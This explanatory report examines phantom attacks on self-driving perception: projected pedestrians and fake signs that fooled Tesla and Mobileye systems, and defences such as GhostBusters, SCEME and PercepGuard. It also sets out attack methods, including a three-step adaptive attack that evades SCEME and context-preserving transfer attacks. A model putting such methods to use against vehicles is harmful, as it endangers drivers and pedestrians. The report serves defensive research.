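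The second part of the explanation is harder to check for a car on sale because its training data is private, but it is consistent with how public datasets such as *CityPersons* are labelled. It is also consistent with the team's later success in training a separate checker on labelled phantoms. That success shows that the camera images contained enough information to expose the phantoms, but it doesn't explain why Tesla's detector failed to use it.

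### What the tests reveal about the car's sensors

The Model X had a forward-facing radar and ultrasonic sensors as well as cameras, but light on asphalt gives neither the radar nor the ultrasonic sensors a solid object to detect. In *Demo*, Nassi and colleagues state that the car resolves the disagreement between the camera and the depth sensors by treating the phantom as real. On the web page, they say only that they believe a "better safe than sorry" policy probably caused the braking.

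The tests recorded what the dashboard displayed and what the car did. The false pedestrian evidently reached the software that controls the brakes, and nothing after the camera blocked it. This does not show that the software compared the sensors and gave priority to the camera. It may never have required radar to confirm a pedestrian, since a person reflects radio waves much more weakly than a car does. Ultrasonic sensors, which carmakers use mainly for parking, reach only a few metres, so they could not have contributed for most of the approach. Choosing between these explanations would require the car's internal logs.

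The advertisement is even weaker evidence about sensor disagreement. The television was a solid object standing in the road, at the same distance as the stop sign on its screen, so a radar echo from it would not have contradicted the camera. The sign's flatness would not have distinguished it from a real stop sign, which is also flat. Its context showed that it was fake, because it was inside an advertisement, appeared suddenly and vanished half a second later.

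The same distinction limits a claim that Charlie Miller, then lead security architect for autonomous vehicles at Cruise, made in *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, a WIRED article reposted by Ben-Gurion University. He said lidar would not have been susceptible, because it measures distance and velocity whatever the billboard shows. This is plausible for a projected pedestrian, but a car with lidar still needs a camera to read a stop sign. Nassi's team did not test cars with lidar.

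### How Mobileye and Tesla replied

The team kept both companies informed by email from May to October 2019. Ars Technica's *Signs from above* made Mobileye's view public. Its reporter had joined a call with senior executives, who did not accept that the demonstration was "spoofing", a word they reserved for inputs that a person would not be expected to recognise as an attack. The reporter paraphrased them as saying that there was no exploit, vulnerability or flaw, because the system had seen an image of a street sign and accepted it. Threatpost later printed almost the same words as a quotation from Mobileye, relayed by the researchers.

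The executives also said that this level of image recognition would be sufficient in a semi-autonomous car, where other inputs, such as GPS, would counteract the bad data. Mobileye made a similar argument about a different attack on signs in February 2020, telling Fortune (2020) that autonomous vehicles would not rely on sensing alone and would have support from crowd-sourced maps. In effect, Mobileye proposed leaving the detector unchanged and checking its output against context. This could work for the 90 km/h sign, since a map can store the limit for each street, but a map cannot show whether somebody is standing in the road at that moment.

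According to the researchers, Tesla at first declined to comment because they had modified the car by switching on an experimental function for recognising stop signs. They replied that this had not influenced the braking for the pedestrian or the steering into the other lane, and they left the stop-sign demonstration out of that version of the paper. The later advertisement test used Tesla's newer onboard computer, HW3. In October 2020 Tesla responded differently, telling the team that Autopilot is only for a fully attentive driver with hands on the wheel. Yisroel Mirsky, a co-author, replied that people do not use it that way.

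*How a $300 projector can fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, Ben-Gurion University's repost of an Ars Technica article, gives some evidence for Mirsky's point. It cites a 2019 survey in which nearly half of the drivers thought it safe to take their hands off the wheel with Autopilot on. Even so, the reporter thought the Tesla had mostly responded reasonably. When the car followed the false lane lines, its owner braked and took over, which is how a Level 2 system is meant to work. That defence is more convincing for steering than for braking, because a driver can correct a drift before it becomes dangerous, but sudden braking has already happened by the time the driver reacts, and a vehicle close behind may hit the car.

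### Evidence from later cars

In 2021, Andy Weedman's Tesla Model 3 had a similar problem without any attacker. While driving on Autopilot, it kept braking on the same stretch of road for no obvious reason. According to Jalopnik's *This Billboard That Confuses Tesla Autopilot Is A Good Reminder*, the cause was a roadside billboard that reminded drivers to stop for school buses and showed a stop sign. Nobody had designed the picture to deceive a car, so Tesla's complaint about modified vehicles does not apply. A longer detection threshold would not have helped either, because the sign was printed and always visible.

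Later experiments differ from the original in important ways. *Transient Adversarial 3D Projection Attacks on Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports success rates of up to 100% in low light, but the tests took place indoors with a one-tenth-scale remote-controlled car, and the projections were optimised against the detector. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested physical fake signs, rather than projections, on two production vehicles. The vehicles displayed the signs' content in 97% of runs, but the measure of success was this display, not braking. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), researchers projected false lane lines in front of a research vehicle on a track.

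As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the projected-pedestrian test on a newer Tesla. The original result is therefore weak evidence about the company's current cars, and it is unclear whether they are easier or harder to fool. An end-to-end network trained on far more driving may have learned to ignore some pictures of people and signs. But Tesla's robotaxis have no radar, so if a phantom fools the cameras, the car has no independent distance measurement to check them against.

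## A check for projected signs that uses light, surface, context and depth

A car with only cameras would have to use its own images to tell a phantom from a real object. Nassi and colleagues proposed a way to do this in the same paper as the attacks on the Tesla. Their program, GhostBusters, classifies traffic signs found by the object detector as real or projected. It needs no extra sensor and no changes to the detector.

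The team compared hundreds of phantoms with images of real objects and identified seven properties that can expose a phantom: size, viewing angle, focus, lighting, surface, context and depth. GhostBusters uses the last four. The wrong size would also be a good clue, but the car can't work out a sign's size without knowing how far away it is, and the team says that takes two cameras facing the same way.

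### From a cropped sign to a decision

The team's US patent application, *Methods for Detecting Phantom Projection Attacks Against Computer Vision Algorithms* (2023), describes the steps. For example, if the camera produces a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel frame and the detector draws a box around a stop sign, the program uses both to prepare four small pictures, one for each of four neural networks.

The surface network receives a tight crop of the sign in full colour. If somebody has projected the sign onto a hedge or a brick wall, the leaves or bricks show through it.

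The light network receives the same crop, but the program replaces each pixel's red, green and blue values with the largest of the three, which discards the colour and keeps the brightness. A painted sign reflects the light that falls on it, while a projection adds its own light and is often too bright for its surroundings. The car's headlights can also wash out a projection's details.

The context network receives a larger crop, for example one-ninth of the frame's area, with the sign in the middle blanked out, and predicts whether a sign belongs there. The depth network also receives a larger crop, but this one shows how the pixels moved since the previous frame.

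Each of the four networks classifies a sign as real or phantom. To combine their results, the program takes the activations (the numbers a network computes internally) from the layer just before each network's answer. In the patent application's example, each network supplies four activations, so the program joins them into a list of 16 and passes it to a fifth network, the combiner, which makes the final classification. These activations hold more information than a real-or-phantom vote would, so the combiner could learn, for instance, that a sign with no visible gap behind it is acceptable if its surface and brightness are normal.

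Nassi and colleagues call this design a committee of experts. They chose it over a single network trained on the whole crop because they expected such a network to rely mainly on brightness, the most obvious clue, and so miss phantoms of normal brightness. The committee has about a million weights, compared with 138 million in VGG16, a well-known image classifier.

### Why the context network never receives the sign

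To train the context network, the team used 20,658 images of good and bad places for a sign. The good places were road scenes with a sign in the centre, and the bad ones were random crops of roads with no sign there. The team blanked out the centre of every image so that the network could learn only from the surroundings. If the signs had stayed visible, the network could have separated the two groups by checking for a sign in the middle. It would then have accepted every phantom, because a phantom looks like a sign.

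The mask also hides some useful evidence around the sign. In the patent application's example, the program shrinks the crop to 128 by 128 pixels and blanks a central square of 45 by 45, which covers about 225 by 127 pixels in the original frame. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the blanked area measures 4.5 by 2.5 metres at a distance of 20 metres, and includes the top of the pole or much of the wall around a projection. The network can still use the rest of the crop to distinguish a roadside from the middle of the road.

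### Optical flow as a test for flat images

The depth network relies on the difference in optical flow between near and distant objects. *On depth prediction for autonomous driving using self-supervised learning* (2024) notes that people also use this cue, called motion parallax, to judge depth.

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second and its camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels. A real sign stands on a pole 20 metres ahead and 3 metres to the right of the camera's path. It appears 1,000 × 3 / 20 = 150 pixels from the centre of expansion and moves outward at 150 × 10 / 20 = 75 pixels per second. A building 60 metres ahead appears right beside the sign in the image. The building's pixels there are also about 150 pixels from the centre, but they move at only 150 × 10 / 60 = 25 pixels per second, so the optical flow drops abruptly to a third at the edge of the sign.

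Suppose somebody projects the same sign onto a wall that faces the car, 20 metres ahead. The sign's pixels and the wall's pixels next to them all move at 75 pixels per second, because they are on the same surface. The flow still increases gradually across the wall, since points farther from the centre move faster, but it doesn't jump at the edge of the sign.

The program turns this flow into a colour picture, with hue showing direction and brightness showing speed. It rescales the speeds within each crop, from the slowest pixel to the fastest, so the car's own speed largely cancels out. The real sign appears as a bright shape on a darker background, while the outline of the projected one is hard to tell from the wall.

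The cue weakens with distance and disappears when the car stops, because a stationary car produces no optical flow. At 30 frames per second, the real sign in this example moves 2.5 pixels between frames and the building 0.8, a difference that software can measure. If the sign were 60 metres away and the building 100, their movements would differ by only about a tenth of a pixel.

Optical flow is also less useful for signs than for people. A real sign is flat, so the flow inside its outline looks the same as for a projection. Only a jump in flow at the edge can distinguish the two, but a real sign mounted on a wall or a bridge, like a projection, has no such jump. Nassi and colleagues acknowledge this exception and rely on the other three networks to handle it.

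A person standing in the road is usually much closer to the car than the background is. The depth of the body itself helps very little, since a difference of 30 centimetres at a distance of 20 metres changes the optical flow by only 1.5%. But a pedestrian projected onto the road stretches away from the car. If the car is travelling at 10 metres per second and the projection's feet are 20 metres ahead and its head 40, the feet move away from the centre of expansion at 50% of their distance from it per second, and the head at only 25%. For a real person 20 metres ahead, both rates are 50%. The team's published results cover signs, so they do not show whether GhostBusters would have rejected the projected pedestrian that made the Tesla brake.

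### The data and the detection rate

The team drove through city streets at night with a dashcam to record real signs, then drove past 40 types of phantom sign projected onto nine surfaces. A traffic-sign detector found and cropped the signs, giving 20,432 images for training and 5,108 for testing. Some of the test images showed phantoms on surfaces that were not in the training set, so a network that had only memorised particular walls would do badly on them.

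GhostBusters, a committee of networks, detected 99.4% of the phantoms with its threshold set so that it rejected no real sign in the test set. The team reported conflicting figures for a single network trained on the same task, 97.6% in one account and 90.6% in the patent application. GhostBusters therefore missed either a quarter or about a sixteenth as many phantoms as the single network.

The team also tested GhostBusters with seven traffic-sign detectors. Without it, between 81.2% and 99.7% of phantoms fooled the detectors. Nassi and colleagues give the phantoms' success rate with GhostBusters as 0.01% in one place and under 1% in another. The second figure fits their other results, because if GhostBusters misses 0.6% of phantoms, roughly 0.5% to 0.6% will get past both it and the detector. A rate of 0.01% is also too small to measure for any one detector, since one image out of 5,108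 is already 0.02%. The 0.01% may be a proportion of 0.01, or 1%, misprinted as a percentage.

These results come from night driving, so they may not apply by day. The team argues that sunlight would drown out a projection. However, the Mobileye 630 PRO accepted some projected signs by day, and *MobilBye* (2019) notes that a better projector might raise the success rate. A checker trained only on night scenes might misjudge a daytime projection or a real sign in bright sun.

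The projector's position also matters when repeating the work. Nassi and colleagues suggest mounting it on the roof of the recording car, because the phantom then stays in one place in the image and is easy to label. But a phantom that travels with the car has almost no optical flow, while the wall behind it moves across the image. A depth network trained on such videos could learn to detect phantoms by their lack of motion, and would then be less reliable when the projector stands beside the road.

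### What each network adds

In an ablation study, researchers remove parts of a system to find out what each part contributes. The table gives the detection rates from the patent application, again with none of the real signs in the test rejected.

| Networks in use | Phantoms detected |
|---|---|
| Context only | 4.9% |
| Depth only | 15.0% |
| Surface only | 79.6% |
| Surface and light | 0% |
| Context and light | 22.1% |
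| Context and depth | 72.5% |
| Light and depth | 98.5% |
| Context and surface | 98.6% |
| Surface and depth | 99.0% |
| All except depth | 66.7% |
| All except surface | 98.7% |
| All except light | 98.7% |
| All except context | 99.3% |
| All four | 99.4% |

Depth looks like the most valuable of the four networks, since removing it lowers the detection rate by almost a third. Removing context lowers it by only a tenth of a percentage point, or about five images at most. This table therefore gives little evidence that context adds much to the other three, although Nassi and colleagues conclude that every network makes a unique and important contribution.

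The figures are erratic, however. Surface alone detects 79.6% of phantoms, but surface and light together detect none. Context and surface detect 98.6%, and adding light reduces this to 66.7%. Extra evidence should not lower detection this much. The probable cause is the strict threshold, which depends entirely on the real sign that looks most like a phantom. If one real sign gets a very high phantom score, the threshold has to rise above it, and every phantom with a lower score is missed. The low rate without depth may therefore be due to one or two real signs with very high scores. Better evidence for depth is that every combination of three or four networks that includes it detects at least 98.7%.

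On the project's web page, Nassi and colleagues report an AUC of 0.99 for an earlier version that used only context, light and surface. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen phantom gets a higher phantom score than a randomly chosen real sign. It averages over all such pairs, so a few badly scored real signs hardly affect it. Performance at the strict threshold matters more to a carmaker that must avoid rejecting real signs.

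The four networks disagreed on 90% of the samples. The team considers this a good sign, because combining networks that always agree is no better than using one. But each sign is either real or projected, so at least one network was wrong on each of those samples. The result therefore depends heavily on how well the combiner selects which network to rely on.

### How far to trust zero false alarms

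The false-alarm rate was zero because the team chose the threshold that produced that rate on the test images. Any checker can achieve this with a high enough threshold. The surface and light checkers together also had no false alarms, but they detected no projected signs.

The size of the test set limits what it can show about how often the program would reject real signs on other roads. If a system makes no errors on n independent images, the 95% upper bound on its true error rate, p, is the solution to (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is roughly 3/n. Even if all 5,108 test images had been real signs, the bound would be about 0.06%. Many of the images were phantoms, and if half were, the bound would be about 0.12%. The images were also not independent, because they came from videos in which successive frames show the same sign. If the test set contained 200 different real signs, a bound based on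 signs instead of frames would be 1.5%.

A check that wrongly rejects 0.06% of real signs would reject one about every 17 hours in a car that passes 100 signs an hour. If that was a stop sign, the car might drive into a junction without stopping. Rejecting a real pedestrian as a phantom could kill someone, while accepting a phantom typically makes the car brake needlessly, which is dangerous but less often fatal.

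Real signs also vastly outnumber phantoms. If one sign in a million were a phantom, a checker with a false-alarm rate of 0.06% would reject about 600 real signs for each phantom it caught. The patent application notes that even a small rate could make the method impractical. In its design, the checker's result is one input to the driving software's decision, so a carmaker need not let the checker overrule the detector outright. The software could, for example, slow the car gently while it collects more frames. That would help if the errors vary from frame to frame, but not if the checker rejects the same unusual sign in every frame.

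Speed is less of an obstacle. GhostBusters took an average of 1.2 milliseconds per sign on an NVIDIA 2080 Ti, a desktop graphics card. That average comes from batches of 500 signs, so it is a better measure of how many signs the program can process per second than of how long a car would wait for one answer. The optical flow also needs a second frame, which takes another 33 milliseconds at 30 frames per second. In that time, a car travelling at 10 metres per second would move about a third of a metre, far less than it would while waiting for a track to last several frames.

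### Attacks on the checker itself

An attacker who knows about GhostBusters could try to fool both it and the detector. Nassi and colleagues tested this with eight white-box methods for altering images. On average, the committee's accuracy under attack was more than 50% higher than the individual networks'. The team explains that an attacker controls the projected pixels but not the physical surface. A smooth wall might pass the surface network's check, but its apparent motion is still that of a wall, and it may be an odd place for a sign.

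*CAPAA* (2025) weakens part of this argument. Projected patterns optimised against one classifier often fail against another, so using several classifiers seemed to offer some protection. *CAPAA* optimises a pattern against several classifiers at once, and the pattern is also robust to changes in the camera's position. It targets ordinary image classifiers, not phantom detectors, but a similar approach might work against the light and surface networks, because their inputs are the projected picture. It would have less effect on the context network, which never receives the sign, or on the depth network, whose input depends on how the wall moves. This is a better reason to include depth and context than their ablation scores.

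### Later fakes and later defences

Two more phantom detectors, PhaDe and DeGhost, appeared in 2024. GhostBusters was trained only on projections, but fakes have spread beyond them. In 2022, Nassi and colleagues put fake signs into printed advertisements. They chose print partly because countermeasures for hacked digital billboards were already available. A printed sign gives off no light and has a smooth surface, so the light and surface clues would probably be much weaker. The depth and context clues might still help, because the sign moves with the billboard and the rest of the advertisement may be visible around the mask.

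*PHANTOM* (2025) uses anamorphic images, which are flat pictures distorted to look three-dimensional from a particular viewpoint. Several object detectors with different designs classified them as real vehicles. The paper argues that adversarial training, in which developers add examples of an attack to the training data, cannot cover every geometric variation of these pictures. Checking optical flow could in principle avoid this problem, because a flat picture moves with the surface it is on, whatever its shape. This test also suits vehicles better than signs, because a real vehicle stands well clear of the road surface.

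Making the main recognition model more robust would not prevent attacks that use projected signs. In *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025) adapted vision-language models, which process both images and text, to recognise signs, keep to lanes and detect vehicles. Under attack, the accuracy of conventional networks fell by 33% to 74%, while that of the adapted models fell by less than 8% on average. This is a strong result against patterns that make a model misread what is in front of it, but a projected stop sign is an accurate image of a stop sign, and a model that reads it correctly can still make the car brake. The researchers also studied running their models alongside a car's existing perception software, a setup that could include a separate check for phantoms.

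*MirrorGuard* (2026) also combines several kinds of physical evidence, but for lidar. It defends against mirrors that redirect laser pulses so that the lidar reports an object where there is none. It checks the suspected object's position, reflectivity and behaviour over time, and also applies an opacity test. For example, if the lidar reports a point 20 metres away, but the beam would have had to pass through a solid board 12 metres away to reach it, the lidar could not have detected anything there. An object fails the test if enough of its points are impossible in this way. Unlike GhostBusters' surface and light networks, this test does not depend on what the fake looks like.

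## Checking a detected object against the rest of the scene

GhostBusters' context network uses one small crop of the image to check whether a sign fits its surroundings. Other checks use more of the scene, such as which objects appear together, how they move, or what a map lists at that spot. Several errors that occurred without an attack suggest what these broader checks could catch.

### Errors without an attacker

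Nassi's team published an example in which the detector Faster R-CNN marked people in advertisements as pedestrians. Checking the area around these people would have shown that they were pictures on a panel.

Tesla owners reported odder cases in 2020 and 2021. Gulf Today (2021) describes a video by Jordan Nelson, whose car kept mistaking a bright moon for a yellow traffic light, warning him and trying to slow down. *Tesla's Full Self-Driving tech keeps getting fooled by the moon* (Levin) mentions a second owner with the same problem, and others whose cars mistook the sun for a red light.

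Comparing camera frames as the car moved would have corrected both errors. The moon is about half a degree wide, so a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels shows it about 9 pixels across. A traffic-light lamp 30 centimetres wide looks that big from 33 metres away. A car travelling at 30 metres per second would pass the lamp in about a second, and the lamp's image would grow quickly as the car approached, while the moon's image would stay the same size.

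In Jalopnik's *Tesla Autopilot Glitch Makes For Something That Looks Like A Pretty Fun Video Game*, a Model 3 travelling at about 80 mph displays a stream of traffic lights flying out of the truck ahead. Futurism's *Who put all these traffic lights in the middle of the road?* reports that the truck was carrying three traffic lights, which were switched off. These lights moved with the truck, which working traffic lights would not do, but the display suggests that the software treated each one as fixed to the road, "passed" it, and then detected it again farther on.

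A map could have corrected two other errors. One Tesla began to slow for a roadside Burger King sign on a 40 mph road, then carried on. The Next Web's *Burger King is exposing a Tesla Autopilot bug* (2020) treated the story with some caution because Burger King was using it in an advertising campaign. Schrader (2020), in *Tesla Autopilot Confuses Red Text on a Flag for Stop Light*, reported a similar mistake involving the word "Coop" on a waving flag.

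These reports are based on owners' videos, not logs from the cars, and they concern software that Tesla has since largely replaced. They are good evidence that such errors happened, but not of how common they were or whether they still occur.

### Which objects occur together

A stop sign usually appears near a stop line, a crossing or a street nameplate. If stickers make a detector read it as a speed-limit sign, the new label doesn't match those surroundings. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020) based a check called SCEME on this idea in *Connecting the Dots*.

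SCEME works with Faster R-CNN, which proposes regions of the image that may contain objects and then labels each one. SCEME links every region to all the others and to the scene as a whole, and updates each region's features with information from these links. It then records a context profile, x, for each region, consisting of the region's features and four lists of numbers that describe how the update changed those features.

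For each class c, Li and colleagues trained an auto-encoder, A_c, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. It learned from normal profiles of that class, so it reconstructs unusual ones badly. SCEME flags a region with the label c if

the difference between x and A_c(x) is above a threshold.

A stop sign that the detector labels "speed limit" therefore goes to the speed-limit auto-encoder, which should reconstruct it poorly. SCEME also has an auto-encoder for background, so it can detect some hiding attacks. The detector nearly always proposes a region for the hidden object, even if it then labels the region as background.

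Li and colleagues tested six kinds of attack on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The AUC for telling altered regions from clean ones ranged from 0.886 to 0.989, where guessing would score 0.5. Relations between objects contributed only part of this, since the AUC was still 0.810 to 0.976 with the region's own features alone, which already include some of the surroundings. A simpler method based only on which objects occur together scored 0.605 and 0.546 on the two attacks it could be applied to.

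Relations improved detection more when false alarms had to be rare. In a test on 1,000 altered stop signs, SCEME detected 54% with the relations and 33% without them at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, it detected 93% with them and 91% without.

The stickers in these tests were added digitally to photographs, and no phantoms were tested. A projected pedestrian would probably be harder for SCEME to detect, because it has the features of a person and appears on a street, where people are normally found.

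### Attacks that preserve context

The attacks in Li and colleagues' tests changed one object and ignored the check. Yin, Li and colleagues (2021), in *ADC*, a paper with several of the same researchers, tried an attacker who knows how SCEME works. The attack has three steps:

1. Change the pixels until the detector gives the object the wrong label.
2. Calculate how the context profiles would have to change for the auto-encoders to accept them.
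3. Change the pixels again, anywhere in the image, to produce both the wrong label and the acceptable profiles.

In most cases, the attack fooled the detector more than 85% of the time and evaded the check more than 80% of the time. This is strong evidence against relying on SCEME when the attacker can edit the whole image, but weaker evidence about a roadside attacker, who can put stickers on a sign but can't change every pixel around it.

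Preserving context also helps attacks transfer to unfamiliar models, because detectors use an object's surroundings. *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection* (Cai, Xie and colleagues, 2021) took account of which objects occur together and their relative positions and sizes. This raised success rates on black-box detectors by up to 20 percentage points over earlier methods. *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors* (2022) reports a similar gain without any trial queries to the target. With a moderate limit on how much the image could change, attacks that respected context succeeded 41% to 50% of the time on three black-box models, compared with 26% to 29% for attacks that ignored it.

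An attacker on the street could much more easily put a fake stop sign at a junction, where it would suit its surroundings without any optimisation.

### Whether an object moves as its label implies

A picture of a person on the back of a truck stays in the middle of the following car's view, even at 40 mph. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) presents PercepGuard, a check that uses this kind of mismatch between an object's label and its motion. The tracker links a series of boxes to each object, each described by its centre, height and width. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, predicts the object's class from these numbers without using pixels. If its prediction differs from the detector's label, PercepGuard raises an alarm.

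An attacker who knows about the check can try to change the box as well as the label, for instance by making a car's wide box tall and narrow like a person's. To make this harder, Man and colleagues added the self-driving car's speed and its speed relative to the object to the check. The table gives results for attacks that cause a car to be labeled as a person.

| Attack | Data | Speeds used | Attacks detected | False alarms |
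|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, attacker unaware of the check | Recorded drives | No | 99.6–100% | 5% |
| Largest patch, attacker aware | Recorded drives | No | 86% | 5% |
| Projection over half the image, attacker aware | Recorded drives | No | 42% | 5% |
| Largest patch, attacker aware | Simulation | Yes | 99% | about 8% |
| The same, plus false readings of the car's speed | Simulation | Yes | 85% | about 8% |
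| The same, plus false lidar readings | Simulation | Yes | 73% | about 8% |

Man and colleagues report in their summary a 99% detection rate against attackers who know about the check, with 5% false alarms. For the largest patch, these two figures come from different datasets. They also say that five frames, or 0.17 seconds at 30 frames per second, are enough for a decision. However, their recordings had only five frames per second, so five frames covered about 0.8 seconds of movement.

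Another test of PercepGuard used a 40-inch monitor or a projector to show pictures and adversarial patterns on the back of a pickup truck while a car drove behind it. PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks. In the two it missed, both vehicles were moving at 2 mph, a plausible speed for a pedestrian.

PercepGuard would be less useful against a phantom that stays in one place on the road, because a person standing still would produce a similar track. It would have to detect the unusual way a flat figure's box grows. It also checks an object's label, not its exact position. The attack in *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) shifted boxes slightly, and PercepGuard flagged only 4 of 400 scenes. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes a fixed camouflage pattern whose effect changes with the viewing angle. As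 the car moves, the false position it creates shifts smoothly, like real motion, and can cause unnecessary braking.

PercepGuard's boxes come from the same camera as the label, so one attack can corrupt both. *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) avoids this in a method for detecting disguised drone boats by comparing the camera's label with speed and closing rate from radar. To evade the check, an attacker has to make the boat move like the kind of vessel it imitates, which delays the attack. In tests that joined simulated attacks to recorded boat tracks, the closing-rate check flagged 94–95% of direct approaches at 15 to 20 knots. Combined with the speed check, it wrongly flagged 4.9% of harmless vessels overall but 12.3% of recreational ones. The tests used transponder data instead of radar, so the method still needs a test with real radar.

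Other recent checks compare more kinds of evidence. *PhySense* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) combines an object's size and texture with its movement and its interactions with other objects, such as cars slowing at a stop sign. It detected and corrected over 99% of wrong labels, though attackers who knew about it succeeded more often. *VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) checks whether an object has the parts its label implies.

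Two papers look for disagreement within the car's vision system. *AD²* (2026) compares overlapping cameras and successive frames, while *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares a detector's boxes with the outlines that a second model draws. These methods suit attacks that disturb one model or one view. They could miss a clear picture of a pedestrian, because it could look like a pedestrian to both cameras and both models.

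### Whether a map expects a sign

To check a detected sign against a map, the car needs its own position, the sign's type and estimated position, and a list of known signs. It accepts the sign only if the map has one of the same type within a distance that allows for positioning errors.

*MobilBye* proposes building the list from drivers' reports through a navigation app such as Waze, but warns that false GPS signals or a cyberattack could defeat the check. Nassi and colleagues later suggested a shared database as a defence against signs hidden in printed advertisements. Neither proposal included a test, and there appears to be no published rate for how often a map check detects fake signs.

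Keeping the map current is difficult. *Trust, but Verify* (2022) introduces a dataset with over 200 recorded drives past real changes to roads, and notes that even people find it hard to compare a map with a street. A mismatch between a detected sign and the map may therefore mean that the sign is fake or that the map is out of date.

Reports from many cars would keep the map more up to date but could add new errors. *Assessing the Impact of Fleet Size on Crowdsourced Mapping* (2026) simulates cars that misplace signs, miss them, misread them or report signs that do not exist. Combining reports should remove random mistakes, and a phantom that lasts half a second is unlikely to fool many cars. But a stop sign printed on a billboard could fool every passing car of the same model and might then be added to the map as a real sign.

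*MobilBye* instead recommends putting a QR code on each sign, with a digitally signed record of the sign's type and location. A code copied to another place would fail the check because the recorded location would not match. However, until every real sign had a code, a car could not safely ignore signs without one.

### Real objects in unlikely places

A car must stop for a crossing guard's hand-held stop sign, but the sign could fail all three kinds of check. It may be far from a junction, it moves, and no map lists it. Man and colleagues even give a moving stop sign as an example of an inconsistency that reveals an attack. A language model might infer why the guard is holding the sign, but the checks described here only measure how unusual the sign is.

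A person lying on a motorway is also rare. PercepGuard might raise a false alarm because the person's bounding box is wide, while the pedestrians it was trained on mostly have tall ones.

A rule written to fix one error can cause another. Jalopnik points out that a car trained to ignore stop signs on billboards might also ignore a real one in front of a billboard.

### When fakes are very rare

Rare fakes cause the same problem for these checks as for GhostBusters: most of the objects they flag will be real. Let p be the proportion of detected signs that are fake, r the proportion of fakes that the check flags, and a its false-alarm rate on real signs. The probability that a flagged sign is fake is

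rp / [rp + a(1 − p)].

Nobody knows the true value of p. Suppose it is one in 100,000. Then if cars detect 10 million signs, 100 of them are fake. The table applies the published rates to these signs. This is only an illustration, because Li and colleagues measured false alarms per image region rather than per sign, and Man and colleagues mostly tested road users rather than signs.

| Check | Fakes flagged | Real signs flagged | Share of flags that are fake |
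|---|---|---|---|
| SCEME, strict (54% detected, 0.1% false alarms) | 54 | 10,000 | 0.5% |
| SCEME, loose (93% detected, 10% false alarms) | 93 | 1,000,000 | 0.009% |
| PercepGuard (99% detected, 5% false alarms) | 99 | 500,000 | 0.02% |

At SCEME's strict detection rate, the check could wrongly flag no more than about one real sign in 185,000 for half of its flags to be correct.

Using two checks helps if their errors are independent. A flag from SCEME at its strict setting multiplies the odds that a sign is fake by 0.54/0.001 = 540, and one from PercepGuard multiplies them by 0.99/0.05, or about 20. Together, the two flags raise the probability from one in 100,000 to about 10%. But a crossing guard's sign is unusual in both position and movement, so the checks' errors are not independent for it, and the true probability would be lower.

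Man and colleagues recommend that a check send the planner a warning rather than an instruction to ignore the object, because a car should not drive through a stop sign just because there is a 10% chance that the sign is fake.

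## A wall painted to look like open road

A flat picture can also hide a solid obstacle behind an image of empty road, which is the reverse of a phantom. Checks on detected objects don't help here because the obstacle is never detected as an object. The car avoids a crash only if it senses that something fills the space ahead.

The best-known example comes from a cartoon joke in which Wile E. Coyote paints a road onto a rock face to trap the Road Runner. Mark Rober, a YouTuber and former NASA engineer, built a full-size version for a video he published on 15 March 2025.

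### Rober's test

Rober put a styrofoam wall across a road and covered it with a picture of the road continuing into the distance. According to ZME Science, a Tesla Model Y on Autopilot drove through the wall at 40 mph (17.9 metres per second), while a Lexus fitted with lidar stopped in front of it. The hole had a jagged cartoon outline because Rober had prepared a section of the wall to break away.

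The wall was the last of six tests. The Lexus passed them all and the Tesla passed three. The Tesla avoided a stationary dummy and one that ran into its path, but hit a child-sized dummy in fog and in heavy rain. Several commentators thought the fog and rain tests mattered more, since drivers meet bad weather far more often than painted walls. But those tests involve a different problem, because fog and spray remove information from the camera image, whereas the Tesla's cameras had a clear view of the wall.

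The picture could not mislead the Lexus in the same way, because a laser pulse returns from a wall 40 metres away in 267 nanoseconds whatever the paint depicts, although lidar has other weaknesses. The Autopian's *Watch A Tesla And A Lidar-Equipped Car* argued that the video was really about cameras and lidar, and that almost any car without lidar would have done as badly. Readers objected that most other carmakers also use radar. One added that polystyrene lets radio waves through, so radar might have missed this wall but would have detected a brick one. The reported comparison did not include a car relying on cameras and radar, so it cannot show whether one would have done better.

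### What the critics said

Luminar, the company that makes the lidar, supplied the Lexus. Rober said the company did not pay him, according to Transport Topics' *Luminar Stock Jumps as Viral Video Backs Its Tech Over Tesla*. Luminar's shares rose 27% on the first trading day after the video came out, and Tesla's fell 4.8%. Tesla North's *Busted* (2025) complained that Luminar's branding appeared throughout the video. The company's involvement is a good reason to repeat the test independently, but it doesn't change what the footage shows the car doing.

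Other critics claimed that Autopilot was off. Rober then released raw footage, which, according to Electrek's *Tesla fans expose Tesla’s own shadiness in attempt to defend Autopilot crash*, shows him switching Autopilot on at about 40 mph. It also shows Autopilot switching itself off just before the impact. Rober replied, as quoted in Tangermann's *Tesla Fans Furious at Video of Tesla Crashing Into Wall*, that he did not know why this happened "17 frames before hitting the wall", but that his feet were not on either pedal.

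The car's stopping distance helps in judging these complaints. Suppose the system needs half a second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. At 17.9 metres per second, the car covers 9 metres while reacting and 17.9² / (2 × 7) = 23 metres while braking, or 32 metres in all. If the video runs at 30 frames per second, 17 frames last 0.57 seconds, in which the car travels 10 metres. Even if it had braked fully from that distance with no delay, it would have hit the wall at about 30 mph, so Autopilot had already failed by the time it switched off.

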